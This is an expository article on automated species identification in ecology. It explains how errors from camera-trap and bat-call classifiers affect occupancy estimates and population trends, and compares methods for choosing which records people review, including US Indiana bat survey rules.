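Statisticians have extended occupancy models to include false reports. The extended model adds q, the weekly chance of a false report at an unoccupied site. If a camera reports the species in y of K weeks, the probability of its record becomes:

ψpʸ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʸ + (1 − ψ)qʸ(1 − q)ᴷ⁻ʸ

Swapping ψ with 1 − ψ, and p with q, leaves the result of this formula unchanged. A species that uses 20% of sites, with p at 0.5 and q at 0.01, produces the same pattern as one that uses 80% of sites, with p at 0.01 and q at 0.5. An analyst can rule out the second case by assuming that true detections are more frequent than false ones. But when the two rates are close, or the species is seldom recorded, the data may still not distinguish the two cases. Santoro and colleagues note that it is often hard to get reliable estimates from these models.

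Records checked by a person show how often the software is wrong. Some newer models also use the software's confidence score, because with a yes-or-no label a barely accepted lynx counts as much as an unmistakable one. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) takes this approach with SpeciesNet. For each species, it records the highest score that any picture received at each camera each day. Its camera-trap data contain 44,231 such records, and the species was actually present in 4,622 of them. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) likewise combines AI scores with manual labels. Both methods reduce dependence on perfect labels, but they still need people to label some of the pictures.

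### Errors in the expert labels

Thornton's team and Santoro's both treated expert labels as correct, although experts also make mistakes. In Doñana, MegaDetector flagged 1,357 pictures that specialists had labelled empty. On rechecking, the specialists changed 370 of those labels, or 27%. Those 370 pictures are under 1% of the total, but nearly three times the number of badger pictures in the study. The recheck could not reveal animals that both the specialists and MegaDetector had missed, or animals that the specialists had misidentified.

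Ecologists have also disputed how well experts can tell Canada lynx from bobcat. In 2018, Gooliaff and Hodges measured experts' agreement by showing them single images, and *Reassessing the success of experts and nonexperts* (2019) replied to their conclusions. A single image is a harder test than much real work. The Doñana specialists, for example, could check the whole photo sequence when unsure.

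Software trained on wrong labels can also learn to make the same mistakes as people. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, trained image classifiers on labels from volunteers in a Kenyan project. They varied the share of volunteers who had to agree before a label counted, from 66% to 100%, and tested the classifiers on 10,260 images labelled by an expert.

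Accepting labels with only 66% agreement generally gave the best results, especially on difficult pictures. Some of those labels must have been wrong, but the classifiers could learn from pictures of distant, badly lit or partly hidden animals, many of which would have been removed if labels had to be unanimous.

When the training set had equal numbers of pictures of each species, the classifiers confused plains zebras and the rarer Grévy's zebras about equally in both directions. When the researchers used all the available pictures, in which common species dominated, the classifiers tended to mistake Grévy's zebras for plains zebras but seldom did the reverse. The volunteers made the same one-sided mistake. The same thing happened with two species of guineafowl.

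Checks that rely on disagreement can miss shared mistakes. A project can ask another person to review an image when a volunteer and a classifier label it differently, but if both label a Grévy's zebra as a plains zebra, the wrong name appears confirmed and a record of the rarer species is lost. Hockerts and colleagues warn that such errors could enter combined results undetected. Their own test has a similar limit because it could not reveal the expert's mistakes.

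In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong training labels affect later estimates. The number of species found at a site stayed fairly accurate even when 10% of the training labels were wrong. Estimates of occupancy and daily activity became less accurate for less common species and for those that resemble others. Hockerts and colleagues point out that Bevan's team spread the wrong labels evenly through the data, whereas people's mistakes concentrate on certain species and on difficult pictures. The real effect on those species could therefore be larger.

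The 85–90% agreement in Thornton's study measures how closely the software matched experts, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Mistakes that both made count as successes, and pictures that only the software got right count as failures. Shared mistakes are plausible because SpeciesNet was trained on human labels. Labels that users verify on Wildlife Insights can also be added to its training data, including any wrong suggestions they accepted.

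### Which surveys can do without review

The evidence supports full automation for studying where common, distinctive, medium-sized or large mammals live and how their distribution varies with elevation or vegetation. The survey also needs enough cameras, running for long enough, to record each species repeatedly. The time saved is then probably worth a small change in the estimates. Todd Michael Anderson of Wake Forest University is using SpeciesNet to analyse about 11 million pictures from the Serengeti in days, after the collection grew too large for volunteers to label. He also runs it on a laptop in the field and moves cameras according to the latest sightings.

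Rare species and close look-alikes still need human review, and a stricter confidence threshold may not be enough to prevent their misidentification. In *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring*, Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues (2023) found that raising the threshold to 95% did not consistently improve results. They got reliable estimates when the software only filtered out empty pictures and people reviewed the rest, which still cut the effort by 97.7%.

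Automated analysis can also miss small, fast animals at night, such as rodents. The Applied Ecologist's *Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests* (2026) describes this limitation in DeepForestVision, a program for African rainforests. Thornton's study left out mammals under 1 kg, so its results don't cover most of these animals.

Automating the study of when animals are active is also risky, because error rates differ between day and night. An analysis by Red Otus, a Colombian network of 446 cameras, suggests that some mammals are becoming more nocturnal. A change of camera or software partway through a study could create a false trend of this kind, whereas software that always missed the same share of animals at night would understate nocturnal activity without creating a trend.

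The same problem affects population trends. If Doñana had used EfficientNet one year and DeepFaune the next, the estimated occupancy of hares and rabbits could have risen from 55% to 76% without any change in the animals. A project that updates its software can avoid this by also running the new version on its old pictures, if it has kept them.

Some uses of camera-trap data don't involve an occupancy model, so repeated observations don't protect them from errors. The first record of a wolf in a valley may depend on one picture, which someone needs to look at. Counting the animals in a group or describing their behaviour requires more information than a species name. According to Ferguson's account, many such uses still need human review.

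Good results in one place may not carry over to another. Hockerts and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sharpe and others in which a classifier for British mammals was substantially less accurate than expected on new camera-trap data. Classifiers can learn the background of their training pictures along with the animals, and the background changes when the camera moves. Thornton's three surveys are good evidence that SpeciesNet works in varied forests of North and Central America. A project elsewhere would need to compare the software's labels with expert labels from its own cameras before it stopped human review.

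## Choosing which camera-trap images people check

Few projects that still need human review have time to look at every picture, so someone has to choose which pictures people check and when they can stop. Tabak (2026) tested both choices in *Which camera-trap images to review?*, using four fully labeled surveys from the United States, South Africa and Malawi. Tabak simulated partial reviews and compared the resulting occupancy estimates with those from a full review.

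### Five ways to choose

Tabak selected whole bursts of pictures, called capture events, not single pictures. The simulations chose events in five ways:

- at random
- from events with animals
- spread across the cameras
- least certain first, starting with the events the classifier was least sure about
- by confirmation, checking the suggestions that an occupancy model would count

Active learning trains a classifier with fewer labels, often by having people first check the pictures the classifier is least certain about. *A Deep Active Learning System for Species Identification and Counting* introduced active learning to camera-trap images to reduce the manual work of training a model. *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning* (2025) presents a method that selects more varied pictures, but its tests on Serengeti images still measured the classifier's accuracy and the number of labels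 it needed. Pictures that greatly improve a classifier may be of little use to an ecologist studying where a species lives.

The confirmation rule is based on the data an occupancy model uses, which record whether a species appeared at a site at least once in a given week. Tabak calls this unit a species-site-week. Fifty pictures of deer from one camera in one week count as a single species-site-week, and one correct identification confirms it.

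### The two-step procedure

Tabak then built confirmation into a human-in-the-loop procedure, which starts with a small sample from every camera and continues in rounds:

1. Review two capture events from each camera.
2. List every species-site-week that the software suggests and no reviewer has confirmed.
3. For each entry on the list, have a reviewer check the event with the most confident suggestion.
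4. Retrain a model of the project's own species on the labels collected so far.
5. Divide the number of species-site-weeks newly confirmed in this round by the number of events reviewed. If the result is below 0.2, stop. Otherwise, go back to item 2.

Reviewers carry on if they check 100 events in a round and confirm 30 new species-site-weeks, but stop if they confirm only 15. Tabak also suggests expecting about 1.5 capture events for each species-site-week found in the initial sample, so a project with 400 of them would plan for about 600 events.

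The table gives the mean absolute error, the average gap between an occupancy estimate and the full review's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Images reviewed | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet alone, where it knew the local animals | None | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| SpeciesNet alone, Malawi | None | 0.24 |
| Random review, counting only reviewed images as detections | 25% | 0.16 to 0.24 |
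| Two-step procedure, counting only reviewed images as detections | 15–27% | 0.04 or less |

With an error of 0.24, a species that uses half the sites could appear to use about a quarter of them, or three-quarters. Even in the surveys where SpeciesNet did well on average, it missed Canada lynx and nyala, a southern African antelope. The two-step procedure kept the error to 0.04 or less with lynx included. Of the five ways of choosing events, confirmation came closest to the full review, and checking the least certain events first did little better than choosing at random.

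In the two-step procedure, reviewers confirmed between 0.6 and 1.0 new species-site-weeks per event checked until they had found 92–98% of the total. The yield then fell below 0.2. This sharp drop makes the stopping rule practical because a project can see it in its own tally without knowing the true total. At 500 images an hour, a rate that *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* uses for its own estimates, a full review of 100,000 images takes 200 hours, while the two-step procedure would take between 30 and 54.

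### Why confirming one report helps more than checking a doubtful picture

Random review tends to miss animals that pass a camera only once or twice. Suppose a species triggers a camera n times in a week and people review a quarter of all events at random. The chance that they see the species at least once is about 1 − 0.75ⁿ. This is 94% for deer that trigger the camera ten times, but 25% for a lynx that passes once. For a scarce species, random review leaves few of the repeated detections that an occupancy model relies on.

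Where SpeciesNet knew the animals, reviewing a quarter of the images at random gave worse estimates than reviewing none, probably because Tabak counted only reviewed images as detections. Random review therefore discarded many correct suggestions along with the wrong ones.

Checking a picture that the software is unsure about may not change the data that go into the occupancy model. Many of these pictures are blurred or dark, or show only part of an animal. The reviewer may find that the picture is empty, be unable to name the animal, or identify a deer that another picture has already confirmed at that camera that week. Checking a confident suggestion of a species that nobody has yet confirmed there that week usually adds a detection. If the suggestion is wrong, the check keeps a false report out of the estimate.

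*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* compares similar rules and supports much, but not all, of this reasoning. Its simulated reviewers checked one species at a time, and each check covered one camera-day, which is all of a camera's pictures from one day, about 35 on average. The paper's method, ACORN, selects the camera-days whose labels should most reduce uncertainty in the occupancy model's results. The table shows how many camera-days reviewers had to check for the median species before its estimated occupancy was, on average, within 0.05 of the estimate from complete labels.

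| Order of review | Using scores from unreviewed pictures too | Using reviewed labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 375 | 825 |
| Highest score first | 125 | 750 |
| Greatest expected reduction in uncertainty | 50 | 325 |

Checking the highest-scoring images first resembles confirmation, but these images often show the species at a camera where reviewers have already found it, and the model could have predicted the answer. Over the first 100 reviews, 48% of the camera-days selected this way came from cameras that nobody had yet reviewed for that species, compared with 64% for ACORN. Tabak's procedure avoids some of this repetition because it requires only one confirmation of each species per site per week.

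In bird recordings, checking the least predictable labels first was only slightly better than random review, as Tabak found with pictures. In camera-trap data, it was nearly as good as the best rules. Its agreement with the conclusions from complete labels averaged 1.4 percentage points below ACORN's over the whole review, compared with 5.2 points below for random review. But this version of the rule used the occupancy model's uncertainty, which accounts for what reviewers have already found at a camera, and scores for unreviewed records still counted as evidence. Tabak's warning about uncertain pictures therefore applies most safely to projects that rank pictures only by the classifier's uncertainty and discard any that people don't review.

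### What the simulations leave out

A simulated reviewer always gives the answer in the existing labels, but real reviewers accept some wrong suggestions, as the emissions experiment showed. In confirmation, reviewers see the software's most confident suggestion for each species-site-week, so many of the wrong suggestions will be species that closely resemble the animal in the image, which are the hardest to reject. If reviewers checked 600 suggestions, of which 60 were wrong, and accepted a third of the wrong ones, the occupancy model would treat 20 false reports as certain detections. A project could reduce this risk by asking reviewers to name the animal before they see the suggestion, though that would take longer than a click.

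The evidence also comes from only four surveys. The stopping threshold of 0.2 matches the point where the yield fell in those same surveys, so a fair test would apply it to new ones. A survey with many look-alikes might yield little in its early rounds, causing people to stop checking images too soon.

When the procedure stopped, 2–8% of the species-site-weeks were still unconfirmed. In a survey with 1,000 species-site-weeks, 20 to 80 would be unconfirmed, and these could include every record of a rare animal.

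The most serious gap is species that the software never suggests. The initial sample of two events per camera gives a project a chance to find them, and retraining can then help the model detect more of them. This is probably how the procedure recovered the lynx that SpeciesNet had missed. But such a small sample can still miss a species. If a species visits ten of a survey's 100 cameras and appears in 2% of the events at each, reviewers who pick two events at random from every camera will see 20 events from those ten cameras. The chance that none of the 20 shows the species is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

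The stopping rule would not reveal the omission, because a round yields few new confirmations both when reviewers have found nearly everything and when the software has run out of correct suggestions. To tell which has happened, someone has to check a random sample of the events the procedure left out, much as fisheries use random audits to correct their totals.

ACORN's stopping rules have a similar weakness. One stops the review when no remaining label is likely to add much information, and another stops it when new labels no longer change the estimates. Both are more closely tied to the final results than Tabak's tally is, and a project can set them separately for each species. But they depend on a model of the scores, and someone must first name the species of interest. The paper tested only the 25 most common species in its camera-trap data, so its figure of 50 camera-days, or about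 three and a half hours of work per species, does not apply to the rare animals that most need review.

### Asking volunteers to look at everything

Some projects need a correct label for every picture, perhaps to study behaviour or count animals. They can use AI to decide how many people check each picture, rather than whether anyone does. *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications* (Huebner, Palmer and Packer, 2024) describes such a system for camera traps in the Serengeti. Before AI, up to 20 volunteers looked at each capture event, and the most common answer became the label.

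In the new system, an event leaves the queue if the software and the first two volunteers all label it empty. If either volunteer disagrees, three more people look and the majority decides. Wildebeest, zebra and impala are common and easy for the software to identify, so when it confidently labels an event as one of them, only five volunteers need to confirm the label. Most other species need 10 to 15 votes, and the research team examines events that still have no majority after 15.

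Huebner's team compared the results with expert labels for 5,314 events. The software alone was wrong 34.9% of the time, and the combined system of software and volunteers was wrong 8.7% of the time. Those figures overstate the errors in an ordinary survey because the researchers included every available record of the rare species. The combined system lowered the error rate only from 7.6% to 5.9% for wildebeest, but from 83% to 3% for the caracal, a medium-sized wild cat that the software usually mislabeled as a lion. Volunteers could see the difference in the ears and tail, while the software was trained on just four caracal images.

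Adding volunteers' votes sometimes raised the error rate. For aardwolves it rose from 37% to 45%, because so many volunteers chose "striped hyena". Huebner and colleagues suggest that volunteers were eager to see a hyena. For Thomson's gazelle it rose from 7.2% to 9.5%, as volunteers confused it with similar antelopes. The test left out empty events and those the experts could not identify, so it doesn't measure how often the system misses an animal by labelling its picture empty.

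The system halved the time needed to classify the pictures. Tabak's procedure saves more time, but this system provides a label for every event and does not depend on the software to suggest each species.

MammalWeb, a British camera-trap project, offers a way to use fewer votes. In *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025) studied 4,849 image sequences that had labels from registered volunteers, an AI model, and anonymous visitors who used touch screens at a museum in Newcastle. Judged against expert labels, the AI was right 78% of the time, the registered volunteers' most popular answer 97%, and the museum visitors' most popular answer 71%.

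The researchers then tested what would happen if the project accepted a label only when people and the AI agreed.

| Who had to agree with the AI | Sequences with agreement | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|
| The first registered volunteer | 3,676 (76%) | 96% |
| The most popular answer among registered volunteers | 3,321 (68%) | 97% |
| The most popular answer among museum visitors | 1,713 (35%) | 98% |

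The museum visitors' result looks best but covers the fewest sequences. Two unreliable sources seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is good evidence, but they also disagree often. The sequences they agree on are probably the easier ones, and someone else would need to label the remaining 65%.

Agreement with the first registered volunteer is more useful in practice. Every animal label it produced was at least 95% reliable, even for species that the AI often got wrong on its own. The label "nothing" was less reliable under all three rules, perhaps because people who see a blurred or partial animal would rather call the picture empty than guess. That leaves 2,230 sequences whose labels the project could accept after one person has checked them. Sharpe and colleagues found that a registered consensus needed six votes to be at least 95% likely to be correct. If the other 2,619 sequences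 each received six votes, volunteers would make about 17,900 classifications in total, compared with 29,100 if every sequence received six.

This design also works better for species the software wasn't trained to recognise. MammalWeb's AI had no training on brown hares, stoats or brown rats, so its label could never match that of a volunteer who correctly named one. When the labels differ, more people check the sequence, which takes more time but doesn't lose the animal. An error can still go undetected if the AI and the volunteer both wrongly label the picture empty.

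### Combining every score with a few manual labels

A project can also keep the AI's uncertain answers and use a statistical model to weight them. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* does this for the body condition of white-tailed deer in North Carolina. Researchers score each deer from 1 (thin and bony) to 5 (plump). For each picture, the AI produces a confidence value for each of the five scores, and the values add up to 1, such as 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.

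The model assumes that each deer has a true condition, y, which nobody observes directly. It combines three kinds of evidence:

P(y | all evidence) ∝ P(y | sex, season and habitat) × P(manual scores | y) × P(AI scores | y)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term describes the AI scores that deer in condition y typically receive. For example, if the AI often gives plump deer a high score for condition 4, the model can learn this from pictures that people have also scored. The manual scores also have an error term, because trained people sometimes disagree about a deer's condition.

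The AI scored 104,464 pictures of lone deer in about 40 minutes, a job that would have taken people more than five months. The analysis included only 92 manual scores. The 40 minutes does not include the time people had already spent scoring another 2,869 pictures to train the AI, or identifying the species and counting the animals in every sequence.

The real deer had no known true scores, so the researchers tested accuracy on 100 simulated data sets. When people scored 10% of the simulated pictures, the combined model correctly detected habitat effects in 98–100% of cases. A simpler method, which kept only AI scores above 90% and treated the highest one as correct, detected them in 69–98% of cases, depending on the effect. Discarding doubtful scores also changed the results for the real deer. A simpler model with a 90% threshold excluded 30% of the sequences and showed no clear link between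 body condition and green, open habitat, while the combined model showed that deer there were in better condition.

The manual labels added surprisingly little. The same model detected the simulated effects in 94–100% of cases using AI scores alone. This is partly because the researchers simulated an AI that usually gave its highest score to the right answer, and the model's assumptions matched the way they had generated the data. Manual labels would matter more if the AI had a consistent bias, and 92 labels, an average of fewer than 20 per condition score, might not be enough to correct it. The researchers say that the model needs a high proportion of manual labels. They leave species identification and the question of which images people should label for later work.

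### A small invented survey

Suppose two cameras, A and B, run for two weeks and record 12 capture events. The software gives each event a label and a confidence score, and the project's staff can check only five of them.

| Event | Camera and week | Software's label | Score | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, week 1 | Deer | 0.99 | Deer |
| 2 | A, week 1 | Deer | 0.63 | Deer |
| 3 | A, week 1 | Deer | 0.52 | Deer |
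| 4 | A, week 1 | Empty | 0.98 | Empty |
| 5 | A, week 2 | Deer | 0.96 | Deer |
| 6 | A, week 2 | Bobcat | 0.90 | Lynx |
| 7 | B, week 1 | Fox | 0.93 | Fox |
| 8 | B, week 1 | Fox | 0.55 | Fox |
| 9 | B, week 1 | Empty | 0.60 | Empty |
| 10 | B, week 2 | Empty | 0.97 | Empty |
| 11 | B, week 2 | Deer | 0.66 | Deer |
| 12 | B, week 2 | Empty | 0.95 | Hare |

The events contain six species-site-weeks: deer at A in both weeks, lynx at A in week 2, fox at B in week 1, and deer and hare at B in week 2.

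| Rule | Events a person checks | Species-site-weeks found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any five | 3.2 on average |
| Events that the software labels as animals | Any five of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 11 | 3.8 on average |
| Spread across cameras | Two from one camera and three from the other | 3.2 on average |
| Least certain first | 2, 3, 8, 9 and 11 | 3 |
| Confirmation | 1, 5, 6, 7 and 11 | 5 |

Under the least-certain rule, the reviewer checks two pictures of deer from the same week and an empty frame, but never sees the lynx, because the software labelled it a bobcat with high confidence. Under confirmation, the reviewer sees the lynx, but it counts as found only if they reject the label "bobcat". A reviewer who accepts the label misses the lynx and records a species that was never there.

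Under MammalWeb's fastest rule, a volunteer looks at all 12 events, which would exceed the budget. More people would then check the three empty events and events 6 and 12, where a careful volunteer disagrees with the software. A model like the one for deer condition would use all 12 scores and need only a few manual labels, but it could not learn from so few events how reliable the scores are.

Reviewers who only do the confirmation step will never see the hare in event 12. Tabak's full procedure starts with a check of two events from each camera, so reviewers who pick those events at random have a one-in-three chance of seeing the hare.

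## Automatic identification of bat calls in Britain and the United States

Bat surveys depend on software even more than camera-trap surveys do, because people can't hear most bat calls and seldom see the bat calling. In Britain, a volunteer survey uses automatic identification to track national bat populations. In the United States, developers use it to check planned building sites for endangered bats. The British survey works only if the error rate stays steady from year to year, while a US survey can fail if the software misses a few calls at a single site.

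### From sound to species record

Bats find their way and their prey by calling and listening for echoes. *Bad* (2026), a paper on a bat activity detector, gives the typical length of a pulse as 1 to 20 milliseconds and the range of pitches as 10 to 120 kilohertz.

Human hearing stops at about 20 kilohertz. A recorder needs at least two samples for each cycle of a sound wave, so one that takes 384,000 samples a second can capture pitches up to 192 kilohertz.

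Software turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture that shows time from left to right, pitch from bottom to top and loudness as brightness. Surveyors can also slow the sound down or shift it into the audible range, as *First-of-its-kind AI model for bioacoustic detection* (2025) explains. Even with these methods, identification isn't easy, because a bat's call is simpler than a bird's song and changes with the bat's surroundings, and related species that hunt in similar places can sound nearly the same.

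The British survey uses BatDetect2, an AI program that searches the spectrogram, draws a box around each call and gives the call a species label and a score. A label that scores above the survey's threshold can become a species record when combined with the place and time of the recording.

In *Towards a General Approach for Bat Echolocation Detection and Classification*, Mac Aodha, Martínez Balvanera and colleagues (2022) report that their program achieved a mean average precision of 0.88 for 17 UK species, compared with 0.71 for an older method based on call measurements. Average precision summarises a program's precision across all levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mean is taken over species. A score of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of labels are right, and the mean can hide weak results for individual species. Fourteen species at 0.95 and three at 0.55 would also average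 0.88. The program's download page, *BatDetect2*, strongly recommends testing it on recordings of known species before using it to assess biodiversity.

### The British Bat Survey

The Bat Conservation Trust, a British charity, tried out the British Bat Survey in 2019 and 2022 and took it nationwide in 2023. According to the Trust's *British Bat Survey (BBatS)*, each volunteer chooses a one-kilometre square, leaves a small recorder called an AudioMoth at a set point for five nights, and puts it back in the same spot two weeks later for another five.

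BatDetect2 labels the calls, and experts check the uncertain ones and those of rare or hard-to-identify species. The verified calls go back into the program's training data, and the records feed into national population trends. Ammar and colleagues praise the survey's annual peer-reviewed reports and its filters against recording human speech. Katherine Boughey of the Trust co-wrote both their review and the BatDetect2 paper, so the review is not an independent assessment of the survey.

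In a related survey, Bat Conservation Trust's *Forestry England Passive Acoustic Bat Survey*, staff first screen BatDetect2's labels by score and location. They then check every remaining record by hand, except those of common pipistrelles, soprano pipistrelles and the *Myotis* group. The survey records bats of the genus *Myotis*, which have very similar calls, as a group rather than by species.

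### Confident mistakes in common species

Checking the software's identifications of rare species by hand keeps false records out of the data, but it can't catch rare bats that the software has labelled with high confidence as common species.

Suppose software labels 20,000 recordings in a survey "common pipistrelle" with high scores, but 1% of them are really of a scarce species. It labels another 100 recordings as the scarce species, and experts confirm 80. Every published record of the scarce species is then correct, but the survey has found only 80 of its 280 recordings, or 29%. The other 200 are missed because nobody checks the high-scoring common pipistrelle labels. Those labels are still 99% correct, so their accuracy does not reveal the missed recordings.

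Retraining the model on experts' corrections doesn't solve this problem. Experts correct only the calls they see, so the training data gain examples of rare and doubtful calls but few of the model's confident mistakes. Checking a random 300 of the 20,000 recordings would give experts about a 95% chance of finding at least one confident mistake.

Bats in Churches, another project run with the Trust, uses a different rule. According to its *A world beyond our earshot*, software first produces a list of species from the recordings. One expert then identifies at least one recording of each species, and a second expert confirms the identification. This verifies a species list efficiently, but it gives little information about how many of the other labels are right, so it wouldn't support a count of bat activity.

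### Setting a threshold by score band

A survey can measure errors among high-scoring identifications by checking a random sample from every score range, including the highest. The table below uses invented figures for 12,000 recordings that software has labelled as one species. An expert checks 100 recordings from each range.

| Score | Recordings | Correct out of 100 checked | Precision if the survey keeps this band and those above | Share of correct labels kept |
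|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 4,000 | 98 | 98% | 44% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 2,000 | 94 | 97% | 65% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 1,500 | 84 | 94% | 79% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 1,500 | 62 | 89% | 90% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 3,000 | 30 | 74% | 100% |

The precision figures weight each band by its size. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the survey keeps 6,000 labels, of which about 5,800 (3,920 + 1,880), or 97%, are correct. A survey that needs at least 90% precision would use a threshold of 0.7. Lowering it to 0.6 would keep more real calls, but nearly four in ten of the added labels would be wrong.

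About 200 of the labels above 0.8 are wrong. An expert who checked only the least certain labels would never see them.

The last column leaves out calls that the software missed or assigned to another species, so it doesn't measure recall. Measuring recall would also require checking a random sample of those recordings. The samples are also small, so 84 correct out of 100 is consistent with a true figure from about 76% to 90%.

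Each species needs its own table. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (2026) found that the best threshold for bird calls varied widely between species and with the purpose of the analysis. Surveyors who need only a total can skip the threshold and add up the estimated correct labels in every band, which gives 8,890 here.

### How a software update can create a false trend

Suppose bats of one species pass a recorder 1,000 times each summer. The old software detects 70% of the passes and the new software detects 84%. If neither produces false detections, the count rises from 700 to 840, and a stable population appears to have grown by 20%. The update could also hide a real decline. If the number of passes fell by 17%, to about 833, the new software would still count about 700.

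More generally, the number of bat passes that software reports is Nr/p, where N is the number of real passes, r is recall and p is precision. A change in either rate can therefore create a false trend. Ommundsen (2022) warns that even small classification errors can considerably bias counts of bat recordings. Most files from a recorder may contain no bats. In one British farmland survey described by the British Trust for Ornithology (BTO), only 13,945 of 79,375 recordings contained bats. Software that wrongly reported bats in 2% of the others would add about 1,300 false records, inflating the total by 9%.

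Software updates affect trends based on presence less for common species. If a bat passes the recorder five times during a survey, both the old and the new software will almost certainly detect it at least once. If it passes only once, the chance of a record rises from 70% with the old software to 84% with the new, so an update can most easily make a rare species appear to recover when it hasn't.

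Software makers change their classifiers. According to the notes for SonoBat (2026), a US program, its latest classifiers can name calls that earlier ones left unidentified. One set for the western states, dated 27 May 2026, had a bug that left many canyon bat calls unnamed or wrongly named, and the company replaced it with a set dated 7 June. The company recommends deleting old classifiers after an update. That prevents mix-ups, but a long-term survey needs the old version, or its saved results, to measure what the update changed. The model in BatDetect2's new test version was trained in the same way and on the same data as before, but the developers expect small differences in the results.

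As with camera-trap pictures, the remedy is to run the new software on the old recordings too. Both summers in the example would then show 840 passes. This works only if the survey has kept all its recordings, including those in which the old software found nothing. If it kept only the 700 passes that the old software detected, the new software could find at most 700 for the first summer, against 840 for the second, and the false trend would remain.

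At 384,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, an hour of uncompressed sound takes up about 2.8 gigabytes, and an eight-hour night takes up 22. The British Bat Survey limits its costs partly through what Ammar and colleagues call "selective audio storage", but the recordings it keeps will determine which future comparisons are possible. It is cheaper to keep a random sample of complete nights from each year than to keep everything, and running both versions on that sample shows how much to adjust the older counts. The farmland survey put its recordings into low-cost long-term storage and retrieved a copy at the end of the season for manual auditing.

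### US rules for the Indiana bat

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Range-wide Indiana Bat and Northern Long-Eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (2026) describe how to determine whether protected bats are present at a site. The current version, from March 2026, also covers the tricolored bat. Surveys are voluntary, but a negative result normally remains valid for at least five years, and a developer can't overturn a positive one by surveying again. For the Indiana bat, each 123 acres of habitat requires at least ten detector-nights, where a detector-night is one recorder running for one night.

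Surveyors must run approved software on every night's recordings. The software labels each file and calculates a p-value for each species. A low p-value means the software has applied that species' label more often than its known mistakes would explain. The guidelines then set out what happens for each site and night.

| Software's result | What the surveyor does |
|---|---|
| No files labelled as the protected species | Stops, with no manual check |
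| At least one file, p-value of 0.05 or less | Accepts that the species is present, or has an expert review the recordings |
| At least one file, p-value above 0.05 | Ignores the p-value and assumes the species is present, or has an expert review the recordings |

The software can therefore establish absence on its own, and presence if the developer accepts the result. A manual check is required only to reject a positive result. With two of the three approved programs, an expert who can't confirm the labelled files must look through all the other files of high enough pitch, including those the software couldn't identify. An expert checking a wrong label may therefore find an Indiana bat that the software missed. The agency prefers to keep a positive label unless the expert clearly explains why the call couldn't belong to the protected species.

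Earlier rules gave the software more power to rule a species out. A p-value above 0.05 counted as absence even if the software had labelled some files as Indiana bats. *Maximum likelihood estimators are ineffective for acoustic detection of rare bat species* (Hopp, Solick and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on thousands of artificial nights assembled from recordings of known bats. The test used only files that the programs had already labelled correctly, so any failure came from the p-value. Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat, two of the approved programs, needed 8 to 10 Indiana bat files in a night before they reliably reported the species as present.

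At Fort Drum, a military base in New York, the rare Indiana bat made up about 1% of bat activity, so a night with 75 recordings would contain less than one of the species on average. Hopp and colleagues recommended that experts review every file labelled as a protected species. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Automated Acoustic Bat ID Software Programs* (2026) now reports that the agency's own tests found the p-value unreliable for rare species with fewer than 15 files in a night.

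The new rule still works only if the software labels at least one file correctly, or mislabels another bat in a way that prompts a review. *Automated echolocation classifiers vary in accuracy for northeastern U.S. bat species* (Solick, Hopp and colleagues, 2024) tested three programs on 1,500 recordings, including 1,120 of known bats. The table gives recall, then precision.

| Species | BCID | Kaleidoscope Pro | SonoBat |
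|---|---|---|---|
| Big brown bat | 17%, 75% | 88%, 91% | 90%, 95% |
| Tricolored bat | 68%, 98% | 91%, 92% | 97%, 98% |
| Northern long-eared bat | 1%, 9% | 52%, 46% | 38%, 74% |
| Indiana bat | 9%, 6% | 19%, 5% | 41%, 27% |
| Any *Myotis* | 34%, 95% | 97%, 92% | 78%, 99% |

Nineteen out of 20 of Kaleidoscope Pro's Indiana bat labels were wrong, although precision would differ with another mix of species. Solick and colleagues conclude that the programs are good at avoiding false positives, but that doesn't hold for the Indiana bat.

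If a survey recorded ten Indiana bat passes and each had a 19% chance of a correct label, the software would have about a 12% chance (0.81¹⁰) of labelling none of them correctly. At BCID's rate of 9%, that chance rises to 39%. These figures are rough. The test used clear recordings, so field results could be worse, but the agency has since approved newer versions of Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat. BCID may also do better on the simpler type of recording it was designed for. SonoBat has a separate label for calls that could be from either an Indiana bat or a little brown bat, and the guidelines now treat those as possible Indiana bats, which should raise its effective recall.

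The US rules on software changes are stricter than a maker's advice to install the latest version. The agency retests a program when its classifier changes, and surveyors can't switch programs after submitting their final plan. Surveyors must also keep all original recordings for five years so the agency can ask for them if it doubts a negative result. The guidelines don't allow the AudioMoth, the recorder used in the British survey, until it is refined and tested further.

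### How often bat programs disagree

Before researchers had enough recordings of known bats, they compared programs with one another. If two programs name different species for the same recording, at least one is wrong. *The Problem of Low Agreement among Automated Identification Programs for Acoustical Surveys* (2015) found that programs agreed on a recording's species only about 40% of the time. Solick and colleagues cite similar results from Ohio, where two programs agreed on 38% of files, and from Michigan, where agreement on northern long-eared bats was 35%.

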